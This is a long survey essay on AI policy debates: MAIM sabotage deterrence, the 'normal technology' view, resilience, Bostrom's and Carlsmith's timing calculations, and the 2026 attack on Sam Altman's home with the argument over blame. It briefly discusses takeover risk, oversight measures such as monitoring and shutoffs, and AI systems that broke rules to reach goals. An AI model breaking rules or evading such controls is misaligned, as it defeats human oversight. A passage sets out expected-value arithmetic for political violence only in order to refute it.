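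The threat also has to be believable. In a RAND Corporation commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that it isn't, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Abecassis doubts that subtler methods would do better. The Stuxnet attack probably affected only 11 percent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached, and developers who discover tampering with a training run can go back to an earlier copy of the model. In the war games he has seen, sabotage slowed both countries' AI projects but stopped neither.

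A delay may not be enough to deter a state that hopes for world dominance. Suppose a project costs 1 unit and success is worth 100. If sabotage makes the project fail with probability *p*, a government that simply weighs the average gain against the cost will go ahead unless

(1 − *p*) × 100 < 1,

which means that sabotage has to work more than 99 percent of the time. A cautious government would give up sooner, and Abecassis counts this in MAIM's favor. Otherwise, the attackers would have to threaten something worse than the loss of the project, and the risk of war would grow.

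The RAND analysts add that a state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or its rivals destroy the project, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would help even against a state that continues, because that state would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centers, would have a reason to avoid the riskiest methods, and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate. These benefits would be real, but much smaller than the original promise that no state would dare to attempt such a project.

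The two sides make different forecasts about timing. Abecassis says an intelligence recursion might be too fast for anyone to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months or years. If the recursion is very fast, the state that starts it may become too strong to attack before its rivals react, so they have to strike early, on weak evidence. The RAND analysts call the likely result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". If progress is very slow, a rival can probably keep up, and there may never be a lead worth attacking. Wildeford and Delaney make a similar point in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* about the present, when the United States and China are probably only months apart.

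Michael Mazarr, one of the RAND analysts, also rejects the comparison with nuclear deterrence. In his early 2026 essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he explains that deterrence held during the Cold War because each side could retaliate after a nuclear attack, so neither could gain by attacking first. MAIM depends on attacking first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference and compare MAIM to the attacks on Iran's nuclear program. They say it only has to last some years, until states can set up something more stable, with inspections. This position is fairly close to that of MIRI, whose draft treaty also combines inspection with a threat of attack. However, Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat to lead to an agreement, while MIRI would use it to enforce one.

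MAIM also requires states to leave their AI projects open to attack. Delaney notes that its supporters might want data centers to be in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people, and to have cybersecurity below the highest level. But Hendrycks and colleagues also want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, and a company would find it hard to keep them out while staying open to Chinese intelligence.

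Mazarr recommends nearly the reverse. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would hide, disperse and protect its data centers, keep up with the other's progress, and prepare its infrastructure to keep working during disruptions. His RAND colleagues Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to make the AI industry harder to disrupt without slowing it down. Mazarr's plan relies on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, and in some fields long before others, so that no country suddenly gains control of everything. If he is wrong, promises of restraint would do little for the country that fell behind.

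### AI as an ordinary technology

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to develop even more gradually. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they distinguish new AI methods from the products that use them and from the adoption of those products. Methods can improve very quickly, but products and adoption take much longer. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the largest effects on society to take decades.

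They give several examples of the delay. A tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which was no help in finding patients whom nobody had diagnosed. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because each improvement needed cautious trials on real roads. Electric power had little effect on productivity until factory owners redesigned their buildings around it, nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station.

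Even AI that anyone can use for free may change less than its popularity suggests. Researchers estimated that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. They put the gain in labor productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percent, which implies a gain of about 25 percent in the hours when people used it. These figures are two years old and people may use AI more now, so they are better evidence that popularity can mislead than of current use.

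Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will keep becoming more capable, but they deny that a capable system must become powerful, since people decide what it may control. A company can limit a system's access to the minimum it needs, monitor its actions, and build in automatic shutoffs like those stock exchanges use to halt trading in a crash. Most work on superintelligence starts from the assumption that very capable systems will gain power, and aims to give them the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep them from gaining power.

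They also make two testable predictions, that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They don't count persuading someone to give to charity, because people often do that willingly.

Scott Alexander replied for the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon becomes superhuman and may destroy humanity. Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology* describes how the journalist Ezra Klein used the scenario and Narayanan and Kapoor's essay as opposing visions of the next few years. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Alexander and his colleagues predict that AI will begin to improve itself in a loop within two to ten years, and that the resulting systems will be able to do what Narayanan and Kapoor consider impossible. Narayanan and Kapoor think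 it more likely that AI will gradually take over more of the research, with no single moment when the loop begins.

The evidence about hospitals and factories does little to settle this dispute. A hospital may take years to adopt a new AI system, but its developer can use it for AI research the same day. If such research alone could produce a dangerous system, slow adoption elsewhere would offer little protection. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that the risks come mainly from deployment, and that AI can learn only so much without real-world experiments. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, because much of it is secret and it has its own dynamics. Hendrycks and his co-authors are mainly worried about military uses, so someone could accept nearly everything in *AI as Normal Technology* and still fear an arms race between governments.

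### Policy for people who disagree

Governments have to act before anyone knows which forecast is right. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a compromise between the two views won't work, because their remedies conflict. To contain a superintelligence, a government might restrict powerful AI to a few closely supervised companies. But if AI is an ordinary technology, most of the danger comes from people who use it to exploit or dominate others, and giving a few companies control over it increases that danger.

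They also reject the expected-value calculation that long-termists would usually make. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, but nobody has comparable records or a reliable model for an AI catastrophe. Estimates of the risk differ by factors of ten or more. People also disagree about how to value the outcomes, as the argument over future lives shows.

This is a good reason to distrust precise figures, but a government still has to judge the risk. An official who permits a technology because the probability of disaster is unknown is in effect treating that probability as low enough to accept.

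Their objection to drastic measures is partly about liberty. They hold that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This principle rules out a law that only makes sense if the 10¹⁶ people who might one day live count as much as those alive today. It less clearly rules out a ban to protect living people, since nearly everyone agrees that their deaths would be bad and the dispute is only about the forecast. Governments often restrict people because of disputed forecasts, as they do early in an epidemic. People who fear AI can also say that they never agreed to let companies endanger their lives.

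Narayanan and Kapoor call a takeover by misaligned AI a speculative risk, meaning that it may turn out to be zero once people know more. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, before further measurements settled the question. They want governments to pay for similar learning about AI, through research and reports of accidents and misuse. Watching an asteroid is safe, but if Yudkowsky is right, the experiment that would settle the question about AI is building superintelligence, and nobody would survive to use the result. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that a system has to work reliably in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones, and that developers already test for deception.

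### Why they prefer resilience to restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor use "nonproliferation" for any policy that limits who can obtain powerful AI, including export controls, licenses and bans on open models. They think such policies will fail because the knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so enforcement would have to become steadily harsher. Barnett made the same prediction about a long pause.

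They also consider these policies brittle. If a society's safety depends on keeping a model secret, the whole policy can be defeated by one theft of the model's weights, or by a hostile state learning to train an equally capable model. Relying on a few approved models also means that a flaw in one affects everyone who uses it. In the 2000s, for example, computer worms spread widely because so many people ran Microsoft Windows.

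A restriction that eventually fails can still be worth having if people use the delay to build defenses. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that in practice such restrictions draw attention away from those defenses. That is a danger, but in other fields governments do both at once, as when they restrict dangerous pathogens and also stockpile vaccines.

"AI as Normal Technology" recommends resilience, which means limiting the damage AI can do once it is widespread, instead of preventing its development. The paper sorts resilience measures into four groups and assesses how each would work if its view of AI were wrong.

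| Aim | Examples | If superintelligence is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen society in general | A free press, fair labor markets | Still useful |
| Build knowledge and skills | Research on risks, openness rules for developers, technical experts in government | Still useful |
| Defend against particular dangers | Early warning systems, AI tools for people who fix software, accident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Still useful |
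| Spread AI widely | Open models, more competition, several regulators instead of one | May make superintelligence harder to control |

Against bioterrorism, they would keep tightening access to dangerous materials and equipment, since these controls work whether or not a terrorist has used AI.

People who disagree about nearly everything else in AI policy could support most of this list. The exception is spreading AI widely, which Narayanan and Kapoor recommend "cautiously", while being ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. Releasing open models conflicts with their own principle of preferring policies that do no harm if the assumptions behind them prove false, because a release can't be reversed.

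### Disasters without a recovery

Resilience works best against harm that a society can survive and learn from. If a hostile superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left to recover or improve the safety rules. Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that AI may help attackers more than defenders in some fields, such as engineered diseases, and that there may be only one chance to get an intelligence recursion right.

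A July 2026 paper from RAND argues that resilience becomes more important as AI risks become more severe and spread more easily from one system to another. This is plausible for failures of infrastructure, supply chains or labor markets, where a prepared country would recover sooner. Some of the same preparations could also prevent extinction, for example if an early warning system caught an engineered epidemic before it spread. They would be much less useful against an AI that could anticipate the defenses and wait until it could defeat them all.

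Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that a system that broke rules to reach its goal would soon be shut down and redesigned, and the companies' training pauses in 2026 broadly fit this prediction. The same events also show that dangerous behavior can appear in systems their developers have already tested. Shutting down and redesigning a system is an adequate response only if its failures stay small enough to correct.

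Long-termists have a further reason to give resilience a lower priority. It is most useful against disasters that leave civilization able to recover, and Bostrom doesn't count these as existential catastrophes. Someone who counts only people now living would make preventing a billion deaths a very high priority, and might reasonably spend more on resilience than a strong long-termist who agreed with them on every probability.

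## How long to wait: the costs of delay, 2026

If superintelligence would cure diseases and prevent other disasters, each year spent waiting for it means deaths it could have prevented. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated the number of potential lives lost to slow technological progress. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10¹⁰ people, humanity loses more than ten trillion potential lives for every second it delays settling them.

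This looks like an argument for developing technology as fast as possible. Bostrom drew a different lesson, because galaxies last for billions of years, while people can realistically delay progress only by years or decades. If the future lasts a billion years, one percent of it is

0.01 × 10⁹ years = 10⁷ years,

so lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of at least 10 million years. By this reasoning, almost any pause that makes a catastrophe less likely is worth having.

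The same paper considers a "person-affecting" view, on which we owe nothing to people who will never exist. Extinction would then be bad mainly because it would take an average of 40 years from each living person. But some of those people might survive until technology could stop aging, and Bostrom thought it unwise to put the chance of this below 1 percent. So anyone who holds this view has to weigh speed against safety.

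### Bostrom's 2026 calculation

More than twenty years later, Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) worked out that trade-off for people now alive. He compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a patient with heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette. A better surgeon may become available if the patient waits, but the patient may die first, just as about 170,000 people die every day while humanity waits.

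His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has 40 years left. With it, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when

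(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below 97.1 percent. The result depends heavily on the promise of a very long life. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33.3 percent.

Bostrom then assumes that people can wait while safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year. At 10 percent a year, for example, a 50 percent risk falls to 45 percent after one year. These are some of the delays that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recommends.

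| Yearly fall in the risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Delays are longest when research progresses at a moderate pace, because waiting achieves little when there is little progress and a short wait is enough when progress is rapid.

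How long to wait also depends on how people value their future years. The next table keeps safety progress at 10 percent a year and adds one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% |
|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Later years count for less (3% a year) | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after superintelligence is also twice as good | No delay | 6.7 years |
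| People are also reluctant to gamble with their lives | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

These results give less support to a race than the 97 percent figure suggests. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, has compared the chance of an AI takeover to a coin flip if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He concludes in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) that developers should probably slow down now. If a takeover would kill everyone and the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay in Bostrom's model is about seven to eleven years, far longer than the six months that the 2023 letter requested. If the risk falls by only 1 percent a year, the best choice in the basic model is not to delay at all. Nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces the risk, so the model can't be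 used to determine which answer is right.

### Why the model is impatient

Bostrom assumes everyone has the same chance of dying in any year, regardless of age. A life expectancy of 40 years then implies a death rate of 1/40, or 2.5 percent a year. The real rate is about 0.7 percent, because most people die late in life, so the assumption overstates how many people would die during a short delay.

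In the basic model, waiting is worthwhile until the AI risk has fallen to

(1,400*h* − 1) / (1,400*h* + 1,400*k*),

where *h* is the yearly death rate and *k* is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk (0.105 for 10 percent a year). With *h* at 2.5 percent, people should launch once the risk is 18.6 percent, and a risk that starts at 20 percent gets there in eight months. With *h* at 0.73 percent, they should wait until it is 5.9 percent, which takes nearly 12 years. That is somewhat too long, since the people now alive will die at higher rates as they age. But even a death rate of 1 percent gives a wait of more than eight years.

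Better medicine would justify an even longer wait. Bostrom imagines a case in which ordinary science is about to reduce age-related decline by 90 percent. People could then wait 50 years for safer AI with a lower risk of dying than they would face in 10 years of waiting today. A pause that still allowed medical AI would therefore do less harm than one that stopped all AI development.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

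In a later version of the model, Bostrom lets the pace of safety research change. Researchers can study only weaker systems until developers have one capable enough to launch. Researchers can then test that system itself and use it to speed up their work. He expects some weeks or months of very rapid progress, perhaps a year of fairly rapid progress, and then a slowdown. In many cases, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also models safety tests that a dangerous system usually fails, with developers launching early after repeated passes and late after repeated failures.

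Under this plan, developers have to stop when they have the most to gain by continuing. Bostrom acknowledges that the tests are useful only if the people in charge let the results change their decision. Christiano wants to slow down now partly so that governments and companies can build the security and institutions they need to stop later. If they could not stop at the last moment, hurrying to that point would be a mistake even by Bostrom's reasoning.

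In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström, whose doomsday example had earlier tested Bostrom's arithmetic, reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A reader on LessWrong expected people to quote the paper in favor of acceleration despite its disclaimers. Bostrom replied that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct view, or the one he would endorse all things considered, but suggested that it might deserve some seats in a moral parliament. He had planned a companion analysis that counted future generations, but set it aside and says it may never appear.

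The surgery comparison is also weak because a patient decides for himself, while whoever launches superintelligence decides for everyone. Bostrom notes that old, sick or poor people have more reason to want an early launch than young and comfortable people, so no date is best for everybody. His calculation can inform a public decision, but it doesn't justify a company making that decision alone.

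### A year of deaths and a point of risk

A simpler calculation gives the price of one year's delay. About 60 million people die each year, out of some 8.2 billion:

60 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.73 percent.

If superintelligence would end those deaths, a year's delay harms existing people about as much as an additional 0.7 percentage points of extinction risk. If there is only a 50 percent chance that it would, the harm is half as large.

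Future people change the comparison, because a year's delay would hardly affect them. The table uses Bostrom's cautious figure of 10¹⁶ future lives.

| Chance that AI ends ordinary deaths | Weight of each future life | Fall in extinction risk needed to justify a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 0.73 percentage points |
| 50% | None | 0.37 points |
| 10% | None | 0.07 points |
| 100% | One millionth of a present life | 0.33 points |
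| 100% | Same as a present life | 0.0000006 points |

Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent and research cuts the remaining risk by a tenth each year. The first year of delay removes 2 percentage points, well over the 0.73 needed to justify waiting. Each later year removes less, falling to just under 0.7 in the eleventh, so someone who counts only the living and is sure that AI would end ordinary deaths should wait about ten years. If the risk starts at 5 percent, the first year removes only half a point, and the same person shouldn't wait. With that lower starting risk, they should still wait if they give AI only a 50 percent chance of ending those deaths.

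Long halts are harder to justify by their benefit to people alive today. At the present rate, 1.2 billion people would die during ControlAI's 20-year halt, or about 15 percent of the world's population. For someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10 percent, removing the whole risk would not make up for those deaths, unless she doubts that AI would prevent them or gives some weight to future people. During Yudkowsky's 30-year halt, 1.8 billion people would die, or 22 percent of the population, which is still fewer than he expects to die without a halt. People who are less certain of disaster may well need the long-termist premise to justify a halt lasting decades, though they don't need it to justify a short pause.

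The calculation treats all deaths alike. That makes sense if AI would rejuvenate everyone, since an 85-year-old and a child would then have about the same amount to lose. If AI would only improve ordinary medicine, a year's delay counts for less than 0.7 points, because most of the people who die have few years left. Extinction would also destroy things that living people care about and expect to outlast them, such as their children's lives.

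The last row of the table is also misleading because humanity might suffer some other catastrophe while it waited. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, weighs the danger from AI against this background risk rather than against individual deaths. In the model, a risk of a few percent from AI could easily be "a rational gamble for humanity", which surprised its author.

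### Carlsmith's case for restraint

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considered both kinds of cost in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026). He works at Anthropic, one of the companies that a slowdown would restrain, but speaks only for himself. He argues that some opponents of restraint have no plan for the cases in which survival requires it, and that if they admit such cases are realistic, their plan in those cases is to die.

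Carlsmith thinks ignoring future people would be a glaring moral omission. To estimate how delay affects them, he assumes a 0.1 percent chance each year of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI. If safe superintelligence would remove that danger, a year's delay exposes civilization to 0.1 percentage points of existential risk, about a seventh of the loss to people now alive. Thorstad's work gives some reason to doubt that the danger would fall so far. Carlsmith concludes that waiting is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year. He thinks safety research could easily do this for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

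He uses the same reasoning against some supporters of a pause, who would accept one even if the risk from AI were 1 percent or less, or would continue it until someone formally proved AI safe. If the background risk is 0.1 percent a year, ten years of waiting is about as dangerous as a 1 percent risk from AI. The October 2025 statement's demand for "broad scientific consensus" could therefore be too strict if scientists took decades to reach it.

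### Forms of restraint and what time would buy

A company can slow down alone. If it is ahead of its rivals, it can "burn a lead" by using its advantage to do safety work. It can also drop out of the race and publish safety research for everyone to use. Carlsmith likes that neither step requires anyone else's agreement, but a lead may not last long, and companies that stay in the race remain dangerous.

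He has more hope for national regulation. Aircraft makers and nuclear plants already have to show that their products are safe, and he thinks a company that might kill everyone should have to do at least as much. A neutral body would examine its evidence and decide whether it could proceed. The regulator wouldn't need to build AI itself, just as aviation authorities don't build planes.

Carlsmith wants to use the extra time mainly for alignment research on real AI systems, much of it done by other AI systems. A ban on all development would hinder this work. He prefers rules that apply at every stage, with a way to approve the next step once developers meet the safety standard. According to Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares also seem to want superintelligence eventually, but suggest using the time to create a team of genetically engineered geniuses to guide the transition. Anyone as pessimistic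 as they are about current methods has less reason to value a few more years of ordinary research.

Approval is especially difficult between countries. International inspectors might have to learn how an American system worked to judge whether it was safe, and some might pass the secrets to Beijing. China could use those secrets in a hidden project, which would shorten the time the agreement had provided. The countries could share everything openly, but the leader would lose its advantage. They could also stop without agreeing on how to start again, which Carlsmith considers a serious fault in a treaty.

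Carlsmith expects better training methods to undermine any agreement in time, at nearly the rate that MIRI's draft assumes. He cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given performance halves every eight months. If everyone else stops, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power catches up after

log₂ 10 × 8 ≈ 27 months,

and one with a hundredth catches up after about four and a half years. A halt would probably slow this progress, but AI that does research could speed it up. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could prevent dangerous development for at least a few years, and doubts that it could do so for decades.

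He is also less pessimistic than many people about rival states. Suppose the risk of extinction is 50 percent if your country wins a race, 60 percent if the other country wins, and 10 percent if neither races. Racing then lowers the risk from 60 to 50 percent if the other country races, but raises it from 10 to 50 percent if the other country holds back. Each country may do best by copying the other, and one that wrongly expects its rival to race can start the race it feared. But this argument, like the case for a treaty, works only between governments that believe in the danger.

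### How restraint could do harm

Carlsmith worries most that a slowdown could concentrate power. An international agreement might merge all advanced AI development into a single project, or rely on one country with overwhelming military strength to enforce the rules. Whoever controlled the project or the military could misuse that power. To be confident that nobody was secretly improving training methods, governments would need surveillance that he calls "extremely scary in itself". But unrestrained development could also concentrate power in a few companies or a single state, and a slowdown would give people more time to prepare safeguards. He doesn't claim to know which effect is larger.

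Restraint could also help authoritarian governments if democracies slowed down alone or gave up their lead in an agreement. Carlsmith thinks people in AI safety have been too quick to dismiss this danger. A clumsy pause might provoke a political backlash without making AI safer. It might also let idle computing power build up, a problem known as hardware overhang that worried critics in 2023.

He still supports serious efforts toward restraint and thinks even a short delay could help a great deal. But he disagrees with those who want the field to abandon technical work and campaign almost exclusively for a halt. He works for an AI company, so he has an interest in research on advanced systems continuing, though his call for binding safety standards would also burden his employer. His argument for continued research is strongest if a halt would last only a few years, because researchers would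 then need results before it ended.

### Whether a halted effort could restart

In November 2026, writers on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, disagreed about whether an effort to build superintelligence could restart after a halt. One post argued that now is the best chance humanity will have. Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, considers a permanent stop unlikely. In her older AI Impacts essay, *Let's think about slowing down AI*, she complained that people rejected a slowdown without thinking about it, and suggested that the first guess about whether to try should be "a strong 'probably'".

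Even a modest chance of a permanent stop can matter. Suppose a launch today has a 20 percent risk of extinction, and a pause would cut that to 10 percent but has a probability *q* of never ending. If a future without superintelligence is worth nothing by comparison, the pause is better only when

(1 − *q*) × 0.9 > 0.8,

or when *q* is below about 11 percent. If such a future is worth half as much as one with safe superintelligence, the limit rises to 25 percent. Barnett's 2023 estimate of a 10 to 50 percent chance of long, open-ended restrictions covers both limits, although he didn't assume that such restrictions would be permanent.

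Even if Grace is right, her answer is more useful to long-termists than to people alive today. An 80-year halt would be temporary for humanity, but most people alive when it began would die before it ended. For long-termists, a background risk of 0.1 percent a year would add up to about 8 percentage points of existential risk over the halt, which a large enough gain in safety could outweigh.

A halt could become permanent, because MIRI's draft agreement would let either the United States or China block the return to development indefinitely. However, a new government might leave the agreement, and better training methods would make secret projects easier. Carlsmith gives both among his reasons for doubting that a halt could last for decades, and they also make a permanent one unlikely. But a halt that ended this way would end without anyone's approval, and the first developer to resume might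 be the one that cared least about safety.

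## Violence in 2026 and the argument over who is to blame

Most of the drastic measures that long-termists and their associates have discussed would require government action. In April 2026, prosecutors accused a 20-year-old Texan of trying to kill Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The man had written about human extinction, and critics of the AI safety movement blamed the movement's warnings.

### The attack and the court case

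In *Criminal Complaint*, FBI agent Alexis Villalobos (2026) alleges that Daniel Moreno-Gama traveled to San Francisco and, at about 3:37 a.m. on April 10, threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighboring houses that Altman owns. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate. At about 5 a.m. he allegedly hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told security staff he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there and found incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene, a lighter and a document he had apparently written. Neither incident injured anyone.

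Federal prosecutors charged him with attempting to destroy property using explosives, which carries 5 to 20 years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10. The "firearm" is the incendiary device, which the federal definition covers. The chief federal prosecutor in San Francisco said he would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed it was meant to change public policy or coerce officials (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026).

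According to Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*, state prosecutors brought eight more charges, including attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard. The state charges carry penalties of up to life in prison, according to Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026). Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to them on May 5.

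The prosecution and defense disagree about the defendant's state of mind. KTVU's *Man accused of Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman held* reports that his public defender, Diamond Ward, said he is autistic and was in an acute mental health crisis, and called the case "a property crime, at best". The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, told reporters that she had no evidence of mental illness and saw a man who understood what he believed his mission to be.

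The defense's account gained some support at a hearing on July 8. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that the court heard the defendant has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, meaning treatment in place of prosecution. Ward said the defendant had been suffering from acute psychosis, but that the defense was not seeking diversion for the time being. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for August 19 to test whether the evidence is strong enough for a trial. No court had ruled on the allegations at that stage.

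Two days after the firebombing, someone fired a shot from a moving car near Altman's home. Police arrested two people on suspicion of negligently discharging a gun, according to The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing*. OpenAI said the incident was unrelated and that nothing indicated the shooter had targeted Altman's home. Some commentators still counted it as a second attack by opponents of AI.

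### The suspect's writings and his contact with PauseAI

The document police found has three parts. In the first, titled "Your Last Warning", the writer says he killed or attempted to kill Altman, and lists the names and addresses of AI executives and investors. He adds that if he is going to urge others to kill, he "must lead by example". The second part is about "our impending extinction", and the third is a letter to Altman in case he survived.

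Moreno-Gama had expressed the same fear before. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) reports that he published six long posts on Substack between January and March. In "A Eulogy for Man", he compared the arrival of advanced AI to the conquest and genocide that have often followed when a stronger civilization met a weaker one. He blamed "a few insecure men at the top" and praised the Warrior, a figure willing to kill for his ideas. The passages The Decoder quotes don't mention the vast number of people who might live in the distant future, so they aren't evidence that he is a long-termist.

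His known link to the movement is PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. According to PauseAI, he joined its public Discord server about two years before the attack, posted 34 messages and had no other involvement. In early December he wrote there that it was "time to actually act", and a moderator replied that the group would ban anyone who called for violence.

PauseAI says that none of his messages explicitly called for violence, and that its moderators had flagged one as ambiguous. The group has an interest in minimizing the connection. But it also disclosed that a moderator began deleting his messages after the attack, as part of its usual ban process, and stopped when they realized investigators might want them.

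### The case against the movement

Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology*, an opinion piece from the days after the attack, accepts that the movement's leaders sincerely condemn violence. But it argues that their beliefs lead to violence anyway, and that they have built an ideology with "no logical ceiling on justified action".

1. Advanced AI is likely to kill everyone soon.
2. The greater the harm, the more extreme the response it justifies.
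3. Petitions, protests and laws have failed, since companies keep building stronger systems.
4. A consistent believer may therefore use violence.
5. Those who spread the premises share responsibility when somebody does.

Believing that AI could cause extinction, and warning people about it, can't be enough to make someone responsible for the violence. Altman signed the 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI beside nuclear war, so by that standard he would be partly responsible for the attack on his own home. The critics' argument also depends on the claim about extreme responses, which Dossier attributes to the utilitarian ethics that it says most effective altruists openly embrace.

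Many of them do find utilitarianism attractive, but a person can fear extinction without being a utilitarian. Someone who believes in absolute rights can hold that nobody may murder an executive even to save the world. But for utilitarians, and for people who think a large enough disaster can override rights, much depends on whether violence would work.

Here the critics have found a real difficulty. With 8 billion lives at stake, killing one person appears worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than

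1 / (8 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about one in 8 billion. A believer who replies that violence would achieve very little has therefore not answered the argument, since very little is enough. She has to show that it would make matters worse.

She has a good case. Suppose a treaty would lower the risk by five percentage points, and an attack on an executive makes governments slightly less willing to listen, so that the treaty becomes less likely by one in 10,000. The expected loss is

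8 × 10⁹ × 0.05 × 10⁻⁴ = 40,000 lives.

Nobody can measure either probability, so the calculation can come out for or against the attack depending on the guesses a person uses. An angry man who trusts his own guesses is very likely to choose ones that suit him. As with the president in Häggström's doomsday example, even a strict utilitarian does better to follow a firm rule against killing than to calculate case by case.

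Counting future generations doesn't change whether an attack helps or harms overall, because it multiplies both the benefits and the harms. But it makes the victim's life count for almost nothing in comparison, so a strong long-termist needs a rule of this kind even more than other people do.

The claim that institutions have failed is also weak. California had passed a law on frontier AI seven months before the attack, and tens of thousands of people, including former senior American officials, had called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Campaigners may reasonably think this progress is too slow, but a firebomb wouldn't be effective even if lawful methods had failed. OpenAI's board removed Altman for a few days in 2023, and the company went on to build much stronger models. Rival companies in the United States and China would also carry on, so the death of one executive would do nothing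 to prevent the disaster the movement fears.

### The replies

PauseAI said violence against anyone is "antithetical to everything we stand for". Stop AI, another protest group, denied involvement and said it seeks to protect human life. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute said violence and intimidation have no place in the conversation about AI.

Zvi Mowshowitz gives the fullest reply in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*. He fears extinction as much as almost anyone in the debate, and writes that political violence would be immoral even if it worked and that nothing does more damage to a cause. He also complains that when campaigners say violence doesn't work, critics accuse them of being ready to use it if it did. He explains that people dwell on its ineffectiveness because that is the less obvious point, while nearly everyone already agrees that it is wrong.

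Dossier claims that no prominent figure has explained what believers should do if democracy proves too slow. Mowshowitz answers that they still may not use violence. Yudkowsky in effect gave the same answer in his 2023 clarification, when he expected politics to fail and everyone to die but still did not endorse private attacks. There is plenty of evidence that people keep to this rule while facing what they consider certain death, though readers may find that hard to believe. Yudkowsky's circle has expected disaster for many years, and Mowshowitz says that almost all its major voices have consistently condemned violence.

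### Private violence and lawful force

Mowshowitz makes an exception for force that the state needs to enforce the law. Critics may see this as a convenient loophole, because it lets someone condemn a firebombing and still support a treaty ultimately enforced by airstrikes.

A law against large training runs would apply to every company and set the penalty in advance. An executive could avoid punishment by obeying, and a court could correct mistakes. A private attacker, by contrast, decides alone who is guilty, and his victim has no way to comply or appeal. A law could also stop a company's competitors at the same time, which an attack on an individual cannot do.

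This reasoning supports ordinary regulation much better than it supports some of the movement's more drastic ideas. A country that never signed a treaty could not appeal to a court before an airstrike on its data center. Governments would still make the decision openly, so the strike falls somewhere between police work and war. A pivotal act by one laboratory would be worse, because it would be private force on an enormous scale. Anyone who condemns the attack on Altman's home because private people may not impose their will by force should condemn that plan too, even if it would be far more likely to work than the attack was.

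### What a single case can show

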